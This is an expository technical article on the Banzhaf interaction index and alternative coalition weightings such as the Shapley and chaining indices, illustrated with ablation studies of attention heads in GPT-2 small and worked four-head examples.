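# The Banzhaf interaction index and other ways of weighting coalitions when scoring joint effects

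## What an interaction score measures and why it needs a weighting

An interaction score measures how much more or less two parts of a system add to its output together than they do separately. Game theorists devised such scores for players who form coalitions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts, now compute them for language models because removing parts one at a time can hide their joint effects. The joint effect of two parts usually depends on which other parts are working, so a single score has to average over the possible combinations of other parts. The Banzhaf interaction index and its best-known alternative, the Shapley interaction index, are both averages of this kind, and they differ only in how much weight they give to each combination.

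### Components, ablation and the value function

Transformers, the current type of language model, process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A head is a typical component, meaning a part of the network that can be switched off on its own. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads in 12 layers of 12. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies which of them produce one narrow behaviour. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The network assigns every possible next word a score, its logit, and the paper subtracts the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this form, and it favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

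Ablating a head, or switching it off, means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they replaced the output with zero, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which keeps the grammatical information but removes the information that one name occurs twice. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) substitutes the head's output on a single sentence of that kind. These methods can give different numbers, so a score depends on the method of ablation as well as the network.

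Suppose the method is fixed and there are n components. A coalition S is a set of components that stay intact while all the others are ablated. The value function v(S) is the output measured for that coalition, here the mean logit difference. Game theorists usually require the empty coalition to have a value of zero, but nothing below depends on this.

Restoring components can lower v. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while ablating only the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the mechanism for the task lowers it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 are intact and lower it by 1.08 when the 26 are ablated, so it makes little sense to ask what the 118 contribute without specifying which other heads are intact.

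### One pair, four runs

Take two components i and j and fix a context T, the coalition of other components that stay intact while one switches i and j on and off. There are four settings to measure, and the second difference combines them:

Δij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Measuring a joint effect in one context therefore takes four runs of the model over the same prompts. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal interpret the formula as what j adds when i is present minus what j adds when i is absent. Swapping i and j gives the same number. When a higher output is better, a positive second difference is synergy and a negative one is redundancy. If the second difference is zero, the joint effect is the sum of the two separate effects.

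GPT-2 small supplies both. Wang and colleagues found three "Name Mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and several backup heads that do the same job mainly when the Name Movers are out of action. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured one of the backups, head 2 in layer 10, it added 0.05 to the logit difference with the Name Movers intact and 0.31 with them ablated. Treating the Name Movers as one component, the second difference is 0.05 − 0.31 = −0.26, which is redundancy in the ordinary sense of the word. Synergy turns up where one head feeds another. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others, the "S-Inhibition" heads, use that signal to steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. All 36 pairs drawn from these two groups have a positive second difference, between 0.004 and 0.503. (Vaidvanathan and colleagues give their interaction term the opposite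 sign, so a negative value in their paper is synergy in the sense used here.)

The two words describe only the sign of the second difference. GPT-2 small also has "Negative Name Movers", heads that push towards the wrong answer. One of them, head 7 in layer 10, lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 after one particular S-Inhibition head is ablated. The second difference is −0.63, so the pair counts as redundant, although neither head backs up the other. The harmful head does less harm because it has lost its input. A reader who sees only the −0.63 cannot tell this case from one in which one head does back up the other.

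### Why one context does not settle the matter

Suppose a network has just three heads, A, B and C, and the runs come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Context | A and B ablated | only A intact | only B intact | A and B intact | Second difference of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| C intact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = +2 |

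Without C, either head alone brings the output to 1 and adding the other changes nothing. With C, the two together bring it to 4. A researcher who removes heads from the intact model will therefore report synergy, while one who restores heads to a fully ablated model will report redundancy. Both are correct, because the table contains two joint effects of A and B, one with C and one without, and doesn't determine how to combine them.

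A coalition weighting is a set of non-negative weights w(T), one for each context T and summing to 1, used to average the second differences. If the context with C intact gets weight w, the score of A and B is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. At w = 1/2 the score is +0.5, below w = 1/3 the pair is redundant, and at w = 1/3 it appears not to interact. The Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight, while the Shapley index gives every context size the same total weight. These weightings are identical in a three-component system, where a pair has one context of size zero and one of size one, but they can differ when there are four or more components.

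The weighting can change the sign of the score only if the second difference is positive in some contexts and negative in others. Otherwise it affects only the score's size. A standard example of varying sign is the three-player majority game, in which a coalition wins if it has at least two members. Two players are synergistic when the third is absent, because they win only together, and redundant when the third is present, because either would be enough to win. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, calculate the joint effect as 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the third player takes part. With equal weights the joint effect is zero, even though the pair interacts as strongly as possible in every context.

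*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measures how interactions between GPT-2 heads vary with context. It runs all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads on the Mary-and-John task, using five sets of prompts. Each pair therefore has 256 contexts, one for each subset of the other eight heads, and the paper records the pair's largest synergy and largest redundancy across them. Among the three pairs of Name Movers, the largest synergy averaged 0.272 and the largest redundancy 0.165, so the sign seems to depend on which other heads are present, even for heads that supposedly do the same job. Other pairs showed almost entirely one sign. The induction head, one of the detectors of repeated names, had a largest synergy of 0.383 and a largest redundancy of 0.003 when paired with the S-Inhibition heads, but 0.000 and 0.226 when paired with another such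 detector. These figures are maxima over many contexts, and measurement noise alone pushes a maximum up, so a small value on the weaker side is poor evidence that the sign ever changes. The Name Mover values are harder to attribute to noise, but they are averages over three pairs and do not show that any single pair has both signs.

Aghilar and colleagues go further and conclude that synergy and redundancy should be reported separately, not combined into a single signed number. They prove that a single number fails for a three-way parity function, where two inputs give no information about the output until the third is known, but they state explicitly that the proof does not cover every system. But under their alternative, a pair that is synergistic in 255 contexts and redundant in one gets both labels, and the two maxima don't show which was the exception. An average at least accounts for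 how often each sign occurs, provided one can defend the weights.

Much current practice avoids the question by using one context, usually the intact model. For example, *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares the effect of ablating attention heads and feed-forward components together, in several medical language models, with the sum of the two separate effects. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 less than the sum, or about 24% of the sum. In the others the gap was at most 0.36, which the paper does not interpret because of a lack of replication. The paper interprets the AlphaMed-8B shortfall as redundancy. If the effects are losses of output, however, the second difference indicates the opposite, as the table shows. In the intact three-head system, ablating A reduces the output by 3, ablating B reduces it by 3, and ablating both reduces it by 4, which is 2 less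 than the sum. This shortfall is the second difference of +2, and it arises because A and B depend on each other, so once one is gone, ablating the other does little further damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues interpret the same pattern as serial dependency. Before comparing interaction scores from two papers, it is worth checking whether "more than the sum" refers to what the components achieve or to the damage done by removing them.

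### The Möbius coefficient

There is another way to record the same information, and later calculations rely on it. The Möbius coefficient m(S) is the part of the output that belongs to the set S as a whole and to none of its subsets:

m(S) = Σ over R ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) v(R)

A coalition's value is the sum of the coefficients of all its subsets. For a pair, m({i, j}) is the second difference in the empty context, where everything else is ablated. In any other context T, the second difference is the sum of m({i, j} ∪ L) over all subsets L of T, as Fujimoto and colleagues set out. In the three-head table, m({A, B}) = −1 and m({A, B, C}) = 4 − 3 + 2 − 0 = 3, so the three-way term changes the joint effect of A and B from −1 without C to −1 + 3 = +2 with it. If all sets of three or more components had a coefficient of zero, the second difference would be the same in every context and no weighting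 would be needed.

### Where the indices come from

Counting all coalitions equally began with the study of voting. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by how far their chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. This excess is half the probability that the voter's own vote decides the outcome. Penrose's work was forgotten, and Banzhaf reinvented much of it from 1965 on, prompted by US Supreme Court rulings that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's. Banzhaf counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the result. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) point out in *Voting Power Measurement* that he at first disclaimed any assumption about how likely the combinations were, which left him no grounds for counting them equally, and that a year later he justified doing so by assuming that all combinations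 are equally possible a priori.

That argument is reasonable for a constitution, which has to work for votes nobody can foresee. It is less obviously reasonable for a neural network, because every component is intact in ordinary use and the other coalitions exist only when a researcher creates them. Equal weighting may still be a good choice for a network, but it needs a different justification.

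Scores for pairs came from cooperative game theory. Guillermo Owen defined the "co-value" of two players as an average of their second differences that gives each context size the same total weight. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it some twenty years later and interpreted it as a measure of interaction. Michel Grabisch extended it to sets of more than two players, producing the Shapley interaction index, and Marc Roubens introduced the Banzhaf version, which weights all contexts equally. The main application at the time was decision-making with several criteria, where people wanted to know how much two criteria overlap.

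Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, then asked which conditions single out these indices. Linearity requires the score to be a linear function of the coalition values. The dummy axiom requires that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition interacts with nobody. In Fujimoto and colleagues' version of the theorem, these two axioms imply that any interaction score is a weighted sum of second differences. Symmetry, the requirement that players' names make no difference, then makes the weights depend only on the size of the context, but it doesn't determine what they are. Singling out a particular index also takes a recursive axiom, which ties the scores of larger sets to those of smaller ones, and a condition on the values of single players. The result is the Shapley index if these values must add up to the value of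 the full coalition, and the Banzhaf index if the values of two players must add up to the value of the two merged into one. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer either index to someone who is indifferent between those last two conditions.

The choice of weighting also has practical consequences for a network, because it determines which coalitions are worth running. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and each pair has 2^142 contexts (about 5.6 × 10^42), far too many to run the model on them all. One has to estimate the scores from a tiny sample of coalitions, then test whether the signs and rankings hold when the measurements are noisy.

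## Computing the Banzhaf interaction index exactly

A researcher can compute the index exactly by running the model on every coalition of components. Ten heads have 1,024 coalitions, twenty have about a million, and thirty have more than a billion, so exact scores are practical only for small groups. The exact formulas still matter for large networks, because every estimator approximates the exact score and different estimators start from different versions of the formula. The versions look quite unlike one another, and the easiest way to see that they agree is to work through all of them on one small example.

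### The definition

A pair {i, j} has 2^(n−2) contexts, since each of the other n − 2 components may be intact or ablated. The Banzhaf interaction index of the pair is the plain average of its second differences:

I({i, j}) = 1/2^(n−2) × Σ over all contexts T of Δij(T)

The index is the expected joint effect of i and j when a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of the other components stays intact.

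For a set S of s components, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, replace the second difference with a difference of order s. It adds up the outputs for all subsets L of S with alternating signs, and the index averages it over the 2^(n−s) coalitions T that contain no member of S:

I(S) = 1/2^(n−s) × Σ over T, Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(s − |L|) v(T ∪ L)

For a single component, the inner sum has two terms and equals the output with the component minus the output without it. Its average over contexts is the component's Banzhaf value. For a pair, the inner sum has four terms and is the second difference. For a triple, it measures how much the third component changes the joint effect of the other two. The set of all n components has only the empty context, so its index is its Möbius coefficient. The index of the empty set is the mean output over all coalitions.

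### Four heads, sixteen runs

Suppose a network has four heads, A, B, C and D (the outputs are again invented). With A and B both ablated, the output is 0. Either of them alone brings it to 2, and so do both together, unless C and D are also intact, in which case the output is 9. If each letter stands for 1 when the head is intact and 0 when it is ablated, the output is

v = 2A + 2B − 2AB + 7ABCD

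The sixteen coalitions fall into four contexts for the pair {A, B}, one per row.

| Context | A and B ablated | only A intact | only B intact | A and B intact | Second difference of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| only C intact | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| only D intact | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C and D intact | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | +5 |

The index is (−2 − 2 − 2 + 5)/4 = −0.25, so A and B count as slightly redundant overall. The average combines three contexts in which they are clearly redundant with one, the intact network, in which they are strongly synergistic.

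*Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) treats a similarly named quantity, the Banzhaf influence index, which is the average of v(T ∪ S) − v(T) and measures what a set S adds as a block. For A and B it is (2 + 2 + 2 + 9)/4 = 3.75. Each head adds 2 on average when the other is ablated, and subtracting both contributions gives the interaction index, 3.75 − 2 − 2 = −0.25, so a large influence index is not evidence of synergy.

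### One signed sum over all the runs

Every run in the table enters the average exactly once, either with a plus or with a minus. One can therefore forget about contexts and give each run a sign: plus if A and B are in the same state, minus if exactly one of them is intact. Marichal and Mathonet derive the general form:

I(S) = 1/2^(n−s) × Σ over all coalitions T of (−1)^(number of members of S ablated in T) × v(T)

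The values from the four runs with both A and B intact add up to 15, those from the four with neither add up to 0, and those from the eight with exactly one add up to 16. The score is (15 + 0 − 16)/4 = −0.25, as before.

Scoring another pair uses the same runs with different signs. The results of the runs in which A and C are in the same state add up to 19 and the others to 12, so A and C score (19 − 12)/4 = 1.75. Sixteen runs are enough to score all six pairs. The Shapley index also uses a signed sum, but the weight of a run depends on how many components outside the pair are intact, so it can vary from pair to pair.

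The recursive matrices that Grabisch and colleagues use for these conversions also give a quick way of computing every score at once. The method handles one component at a time. It pairs the runs that differ only in that component and replaces their two values with the average and the difference (intact minus ablated). After the last component, the entry for a set S holds a difference over each member of S and an average over everything else, which is the index of S. In the example, averaging over C and D first reduces the table to a single row, 0, 2, 2 and 3.75, and the index is 3.75 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −0.25. Ten components take 5,120 of these steps, which is very little computation next to 1,024 runs of a language model.

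### The Möbius form

The second difference in a context T is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of the pair together with each subset of T. A particular set of k other components lies inside a random context with probability 1/2^k, because each of its members is intact half the time. Averaging over contexts therefore halves a coefficient once for each component outside the pair. The same holds for a set S of any size:

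I(S) = Σ over all sets R that contain S of m(R) / 2^(|R| − |S|)

The score for A and B is the pair's own coefficient of −2 plus a quarter of the four-way coefficient of 7, which gives −2 + 7/4 = −0.25. The other scores are just as quick to compute.

| Set | Möbius coefficient | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0 | 1.9375 |
| A or B | 2 | 1.875 |
| C or D | 0 | 0.875 |
| {A, B} | −2 | −0.25 |
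| any other pair | 0 | 1.75 |
| any triple | 0 | 3.5 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 7 | 7 |

The pair C and D has a Möbius coefficient of zero, and neither C nor D has any effect when A or B is ablated. Their score of 1.75, the same as that of A and C, comes entirely from the four-way term. A pair's positive Banzhaf score may therefore come entirely from larger groups that contain the pair, and the score alone doesn't show whether it does. Exact computation makes it easy to check the Möbius coefficients too.

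### The derivative at one half

Guillermo Owen extended a game from whole coalitions to probabilities. Suppose each component i is intact with probability xi, independently of the others. The expected output is then a polynomial in these probabilities, the multilinear extension of v, and it has the same coefficients as the formula for v itself. In the example it is

E(x) = 2xA + 2xB − 2xAxB + 7xAxBxCxD

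Setting every probability to 0 or 1 recovers the results of the sixteen runs. The mixed derivative with respect to xA and xB is −2 + 7xCxD, which is the expected joint effect of A and B when C and D are intact with probabilities xC and xD. When both probabilities are one half, it equals −2 + 7/4 = −0.25. Grabisch and colleagues describe the Banzhaf index as the derivative at the centre of the cube of all possible probabilities. Setting the probabilities to a different shared value p gives the weighted Banzhaf indices.

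Averaging the derivative over the whole cube gives the same answer. The product xCxD averages 1/4 when xC and xD each range evenly from 0 to 1, so the mean of −2 + 7xCxD is again −0.25. In Marichal and Mathonet's interpretation, someone who has no idea how likely each component is to take part, and who spreads their uncertainty evenly and separately over each one, gets the Banzhaf index. If all the components share a single unknown probability, the result is the Shapley index instead.

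### The best quadratic fit

Suppose we approximate the sixteen outputs with a formula that has a constant, one coefficient per head, one per pair and no higher terms. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors over the coalitions, weighting every coalition equally. Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of pseudo-Boolean functions; applications to game theory*, studied this kind of fit for numerical functions of on-off variables, such as v. They worked out the best fits with single-component terms only and with pair terms added, and found that the single-component coefficients in the simpler fit are the Banzhaf values. Grabisch and colleagues then solved the problem for every degree, showing that the Banzhaf index of a set of size k is its coefficient in the best fit of degree k.

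For the four heads, the best quadratic fit is

1.3125 + 0.25A + 0.25B − 1.75C − 1.75D − 0.25AB + 1.75(AC + AD + BC + BD + CD)

and its pair coefficients match the table above. The reason lies in a standard property of least squares: the errors, multiplied by any formula of degree two or less and added up over all the runs, give zero. The sign that each run receives in the signed sum for A and B is just such a formula, (2A − 1)(2B − 1). The errors therefore contribute nothing to the signed sum, so the fit and the network have the same Banzhaf score for the pair. Since the fit contains no terms above pairs, its second difference for A and B is the same in every context and equals the coefficient.

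The pair coefficients are the exact Banzhaf scores even when the fit is poor. In the example, the fit predicts 6.81 for the intact network, where the output is 9, and accounts for only 76% of the variance across the sixteen runs. The scores are then less useful as a description, because about a quarter of the variation lies in interactions among three or four heads. That share is worth reporting next to the scores.

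The single-head coefficients of a quadratic fit are easy to mistake for Banzhaf values. In the formula above, head A has a coefficient of 0.25 but a Banzhaf value of 1.875. With 0/1 coding, the coefficient is the fit's estimate of what A adds when every other head is ablated. Coding an intact head as +1/2 and an ablated one as −1/2 makes the coefficient equal the Banzhaf value. Marichal and Mathonet's expansion of v around the point one half implies that, in this coding, every coefficient is the Banzhaf index of its set, whatever the degree of the fit.

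### The Fourier form and three misprints

Functions of on-off switches have their own kind of Fourier transform. The coefficient F(S) records how the output varies with whether the number of intact members of S is even or odd. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a paper on finding interactions from a limited number of runs, define it as

F(S) = 1/2^n × Σ over all coalitions T of (−1)^(number of members of S intact in T) × v(T)

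This is the signed sum with two changes. The sign counts the intact members of S where the earlier formula counted the ablated ones, which multiplies everything by (−1)^s, and the divisor is 2^n where the earlier one was 2^(n−s). It follows that

I(S) = (−2)^s × F(S)

For A and B, F = (15 + 0 − 16)/16 = −1/16, so 4F = −0.25. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018) likewise observe in *An axiomatisation of the Banzhaf value and interaction index for multichoice games* that the Banzhaf interaction index and the Fourier transform differ only by a coefficient.

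The appendix to *ProxySPEX* lists conversions from Fourier coefficients to ten different scores, and for Banzhaf interactions of every size it gives −2F(S) instead of (−2)^s F(S). The two agree for a single head, where s = 1. For a pair, the listed formula has the wrong sign and half the correct size, so A and B would score +0.125 and a redundant pair would look synergistic. For a triple, the sign is right but the size is a quarter of what it should be. It looks like a slip in the table, because the row for the coefficients of the best least-squares fit has the correct power. For the largest sets in the fit, that row reduces to (−2)^s F(S). Butler and colleagues chose which heads to prune directly from the Fourier coefficients, so the slip does not affect their pruning results. Anyone who copied the formula to label pairs as redundant or synergistic would mislabel them.

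Two other papers contain errors of the same kind. Ridaoui and colleagues restate the index for a pair with a weight of 1/2^(n−t) on a context of size t, when the weight should be 1/2^(n−2) for every context. With four heads, their weights add up to 9/16 instead of 1 and heavily favour contexts with more heads intact, so A and B would score +0.625. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give c as the score of a pair when the output is c with all three features present and 0 otherwise. By their own definition the score is c/2, the average of 0 without the third feature and c with it. Any implementation should reproduce −0.25 for A and B before it is used on a network, and a pair whose correct score is 1.75 makes a good second test.

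### Linearity, symmetry and the dummy player

Like the Shapley index, the Banzhaf index is linear, so a researcher can score each prompt and average the results, or score the logits of the right and wrong names separately and subtract, and get the same number as from the mean logit difference. This does not hold for nonlinear transformations of the output. If each of two heads adds 1 to a logit difference that starts at 0, they do not interact. But if the researcher converts the logit difference into the probability of the right name as against the wrong one, the outputs are 0.50 with neither head, 0.73 with either head alone and 0.88 with both. The second difference is then −0.08, which looks like redundancy but comes only from the conversion.

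In the example, A and B play identical roles, as do C and D. By symmetry, the pairs AC, AD, BC and BD must therefore have the same score.

Adding a dummy player, a head that contributes the same amount to every coalition, leaves the scores of the other pairs unchanged, because each of their contexts then appears twice, once with the dummy and once without. Marichal and Mathonet prove a more general version of the dummy axiom: if the components split into two groups whose contributions simply add up, every pair with one member in each group scores zero. Zero scores don't imply such a split, as the majority game showed.

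### Merging two components

The Banzhaf index is distinctive in that, when two components are merged into one unit, another component's score with that unit equals the sum of its scores with the two separately. Suppose a researcher always ablates or restores C and D together. The network then has three components and eight coalitions. The joint effect of A and the merged unit is 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0 with B ablated and 9 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 7 with B intact, so the score is 3.5. This is the sum of A's scores with C and with D, 1.75 + 1.75.

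For any value function, A's Banzhaf scores with C and with D add up to its score with the unit made of C and D. If C is restored first, the joint effect of A with the unit is the joint effect of A and C while D is ablated, plus that of A and D once C is intact. If D is restored first, the same total is the joint effect of A and D while C is ablated, plus that of A and C once D is intact. The Banzhaf scores of {A, C} and {A, D} give each of these four terms a weight of one half, so together they equal half of the first sum plus half of the second, which is the total. With unequal weights, the scores would not in general add up to it. The Shapley index, for example, gives A a score of 2.33 with each of C and D but 3.5 with the unit.

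Patel and colleagues, who score the input features of a model, call the property generalised 2-efficiency and justify it with an example from text processing. If one parser keeps "isn't" whole and another splits it into "is" and "n't", the influence of the two pieces should add up to that of the whole word. Patel and colleagues prove that only the Banzhaf index satisfies this property together with symmetry, monotonicity and the limit condition. Monotonicity requires a set's score to be larger in one model than in another if its difference is at least as large in every context and larger in some. The limit condition sets the score of the set of all components equal to its full alternating sum.

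The four-way term 7ABCD shows how these conditions force the halving in the Möbius form. The limit condition gives the set of all four heads a score of 7. If C and D are merged into one unit, then A, B and that unit are all the components, so together they also score 7. By the merging property, the scores of {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} add up to this 7, and by symmetry they are equal, so each is 3.5. A further merger gives each pair 1.75. Every value function is a sum of terms like this one, and Patel and colleagues extend the argument to the whole sum by induction.

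The "2" in the property's name means that it covers merging two units at a time, so head-level scores can't simply be added up into a layer-level score. If B, C and D all merge into one unit, its score with A is 9 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 5, whereas A's separate scores with the three heads add up to −0.25 + 1.75 + 1.75 = 3.25. The totals differ because merging C and D leaves only two contexts for A and B, one with both C and D ablated and one with both intact, which raises the score of A and B from −0.25 to 1.5. Adding this 1.5 to the 3.5 for A and the merged unit of C and D gives 5. Scores therefore have to be recomputed after each merger, and a twelve-head layer needs its own calculation.

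### Totals and comparisons between networks

Banzhaf scores do not add up to the total effect. Restoring all four heads raises the output from 0 to 9, but the four Banzhaf values add up to 1.875 + 1.875 + 0.875 + 0.875 = 5.5. Adding the six pair scores gives 14, and adding the rest gives 35. Game theorists call the missing property efficiency. The Shapley value has it by design, because it was created to divide a total among players. Ridaoui and colleagues argue that efficiency makes no sense in voting, where the question is how often a voter is decisive and there is no total to divide. In a network, the lack of efficiency doesn't matter to a researcher asking whether two heads back each other up, but it means that Banzhaf values can't show that a head accounts for, say, a third of the effect.

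The scores do contain the total, though, in a less obvious form. Grabisch and colleagues give the formula that recovers every output from the full set of scores, and applying it to the difference between the intact and the fully ablated network yields

v(all) − v(none) = sum of the single scores + 1/4 of the triple scores + 1/16 of the scores of sets of five + ...

In the example this is 5.5 + 14/4 = 9. The pair scores cancel from the difference between the intact and ablated outputs because, with heads coded as +1/2 and −1/2, the product for a pair is +1/4 both when every head is intact and when every head is ablated. Pair scores describe how the output behaves between these two extremes, and even accurate pair scores do not determine how much of the total effect is due to interaction.

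A raw score also scales with the output. If one model's logit differences vary ten times as much as another's, its scores may be ten times as large even if the heads work together in the same way in both models. Marichal and Mathonet therefore define a normalised version, which always lies between −1 and 1. For a pair, it is the Banzhaf score divided by four times the standard deviation of the output over all coalitions. In the example the standard deviation is about 2.01, so the normalised score is −0.03 for A and B and 0.22 for every other pair. The squares of the normalised scores for single heads and pairs add up to 0.76, the share of variance that the quadratic fit explained. The pair A and B, the only one with its own coefficient in the formula for the output, accounts for about 0.1% of the variance.

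## The alternative weightings and what speaks for each

Counting every context equally is one way to average second differences. Most of the alternatives in use give the same weight to any two contexts with the same number of intact components. They differ in how they distribute weight across those numbers, from none of the other components intact to all of them, and in how their advocates justify that distribution.

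### Weights by context size

Let w(t) be the weight of a single context with t intact components. A pair's score is then the sum of w(|T|) × Δij(T) over all contexts T. Fujimoto and colleagues call this a cardinal-probabilistic interaction index if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1 over all contexts. Linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry don't guarantee either property, so two more conditions are needed. The first rules out negative weights by requiring that no pair gets a negative score if no pair has a negative second difference in any context. The second makes the weights add up to 1 by requiring that if two components add a fixed amount to every coalition in which both are intact, and nothing otherwise, their score equals that amount.

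The Owen value is a sensible weighting outside this family. It takes account of groups fixed in advance, which in a network might be the heads of each layer, so its weights depend on which components are intact as well as how many. *Dimensions of Power*, a survey by Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), includes it.

The table lists six members of the family. The third column shows how much of a Möbius coefficient goes to the pair when the coefficient belongs to the pair and k other components. The last three columns are for a network with n = 12 heads, where each pair has ten other heads and therefore 1,024 contexts.

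| Index | Weight of one context of size t | Möbius factor | All 10 others ablated | 4 to 6 others intact | All 10 others intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | t!(n−2−t)!/(n−1)! | 1/(k+1) | 9.1% | 27.3% | 9.1% |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(n−2) | 1/2^k | 0.1% | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | p^t (1−p)^(n−2−t) | p^k | 0.0% | 1.3% | 34.9% |
| Chaining | 2(t+1)!(n−2−t)!/n! | 2/(k+2) | 1.5% | 27.3% | 16.7% |
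| Single context, others intact | 1 if t = n−2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Single context, others ablated | 1 if t = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if k = 0, otherwise 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

There are 252 contexts with exactly five of the ten others intact, but only one with all ten intact. The Banzhaf index gives each of these 253 contexts the same weight, so most of the total weight goes to contexts with about half of the others intact. The Shapley index gives the context with all ten intact as much weight as the 252 put together. The two indices differ more in larger networks. In GPT-2 small, where a pair has 142 other heads, more than 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on contexts with 59 to 83 of them intact. Contexts with at least 90% of the others intact get about a tenth of the Shapley weight and practically none of the Banzhaf weight.

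### Restoring components in random order

The usual argument for Shapley weights starts from a fully ablated network whose components are restored one at a time in random order. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution when it is restored. For a pair, one treats i and j as a single unit, restores the resulting n − 1 units in random order, and records the second difference in the context of the components restored before the pair. The pair is equally likely to take any position in the order, so every context size gets the same total weight.

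Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, keep i and j separate. All n components arrive in random order, and one records the second difference when the later of the two arrives. By then many others are usually in place, so the total weight of a context size grows in proportion to t + 1. With twelve heads, an average of 6.7 of the ten others are intact, compared with five under Shapley or Banzhaf. For single components the chaining index is simply the Shapley value, which means that the Shapley value alone does not determine how to score pairs. (Marichal and Roubens once print the Shapley factor in a form that gives a pair only a third of its own Möbius coefficient. The correct factor, which they use later in the paper, gives it the whole.)

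The choice between the Shapley and chaining indices depends on how one thinks a partnership should be scored. A partnership is a set of components that has no effect unless all its members are intact. Suppose the output is 1 when heads A, B and C are all intact and 0 otherwise. A and B form a partnership, and merging them into one unit gives that unit a Shapley value of 1/2. Fujimoto and colleagues' condition of reduced-partnership consistency requires the interaction score of A and B to equal that value. The Shapley index meets this condition, while the chaining index gives 2/3.

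The chaining index satisfies a different condition, partnership allocation, which requires the ratio of a partnership's score to a member's own value to depend only on the size of the partnership. In the example the ratio is 2 (2/3 to 1/3), and it stays 2 if the output is changed to depend only on A and B, whereas the Shapley ratio changes from 1.5 to 2. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on a software library for such scores, draws the same distinction between the two indices.

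The Banzhaf index satisfies both conditions, as does every weighted Banzhaf index with p above zero, because the Möbius factors always give a partnership of two a score of 1/p times the value of either member. Consistency seems the more useful condition for a network, since researchers do merge heads into units and want the scores to agree when they do. It is harder to think of an experiment that needs the fixed ratio.

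### Choosing how much of the network to ablate

Marichal and Mathonet introduced the weighted Banzhaf index for cases in which some coalitions matter more than others, for example because they are more likely to form. They assume that each component is intact with its own probability, independently of the rest, and weight each context by the probability that it occurs. They prove that the index treats all components symmetrically only if these probabilities are equal, in which case a single probability p determines all the weights.

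If many coalitions are drawn in this way, the index is the mean output of those containing both i and j, minus the mean for those with only i, minus the mean for those with only j, plus the mean for those with neither. It does not depend on the probabilities of including i and j themselves. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* derives the same value by finding the best weighted approximation of v that depends on i and j alone and taking the coefficient of their product.

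With p = 0.9 and twelve heads, an average of one of the ten heads outside the pair being scored is ablated. The contexts stay close to the network in ordinary use but vary enough to expose some backup behaviour. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work that used weighted Banzhaf interactions to explain how models match images with text. The difficulty is choosing p, since no axiom makes 0.9 better than 0.8.

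A researcher who has run every coalition can postpone that choice. Marichal and Mathonet give a formula for converting scores from one p to another, and starting from the ordinary Banzhaf scores it reads

score at p = score at 1/2 + (p − 1/2) × (sum of the scores of triples containing the pair) + (p − 1/2)² × (sum of the scores of sets of four containing it) + ...

In the four-head network of the previous section, A and C have a Banzhaf score of 1.75. The two triples that contain them score 3.5 each and the set of four scores 7, so the pair's score at p is 1.75 + 7(p − 1/2) + 7(p − 1/2)². For any pair, the sum of the scores of the triples containing it is the rate at which the pair's score changes as p moves away from one half. When that sum is large relative to the pair's Banzhaf score, the choice of p matters a good deal.

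### One context only

When p is 1, all the weight falls on the intact network, which gives what Fujimoto and colleagues call the external interaction index. This index follows from requiring that a set be measured with everything outside it present. When p is 0, all the weight falls on the network with everything outside the pair ablated, which gives the internal interaction index. This is the pair's Möbius coefficient, and it follows from requiring that a set's score not depend on anything outside the set.

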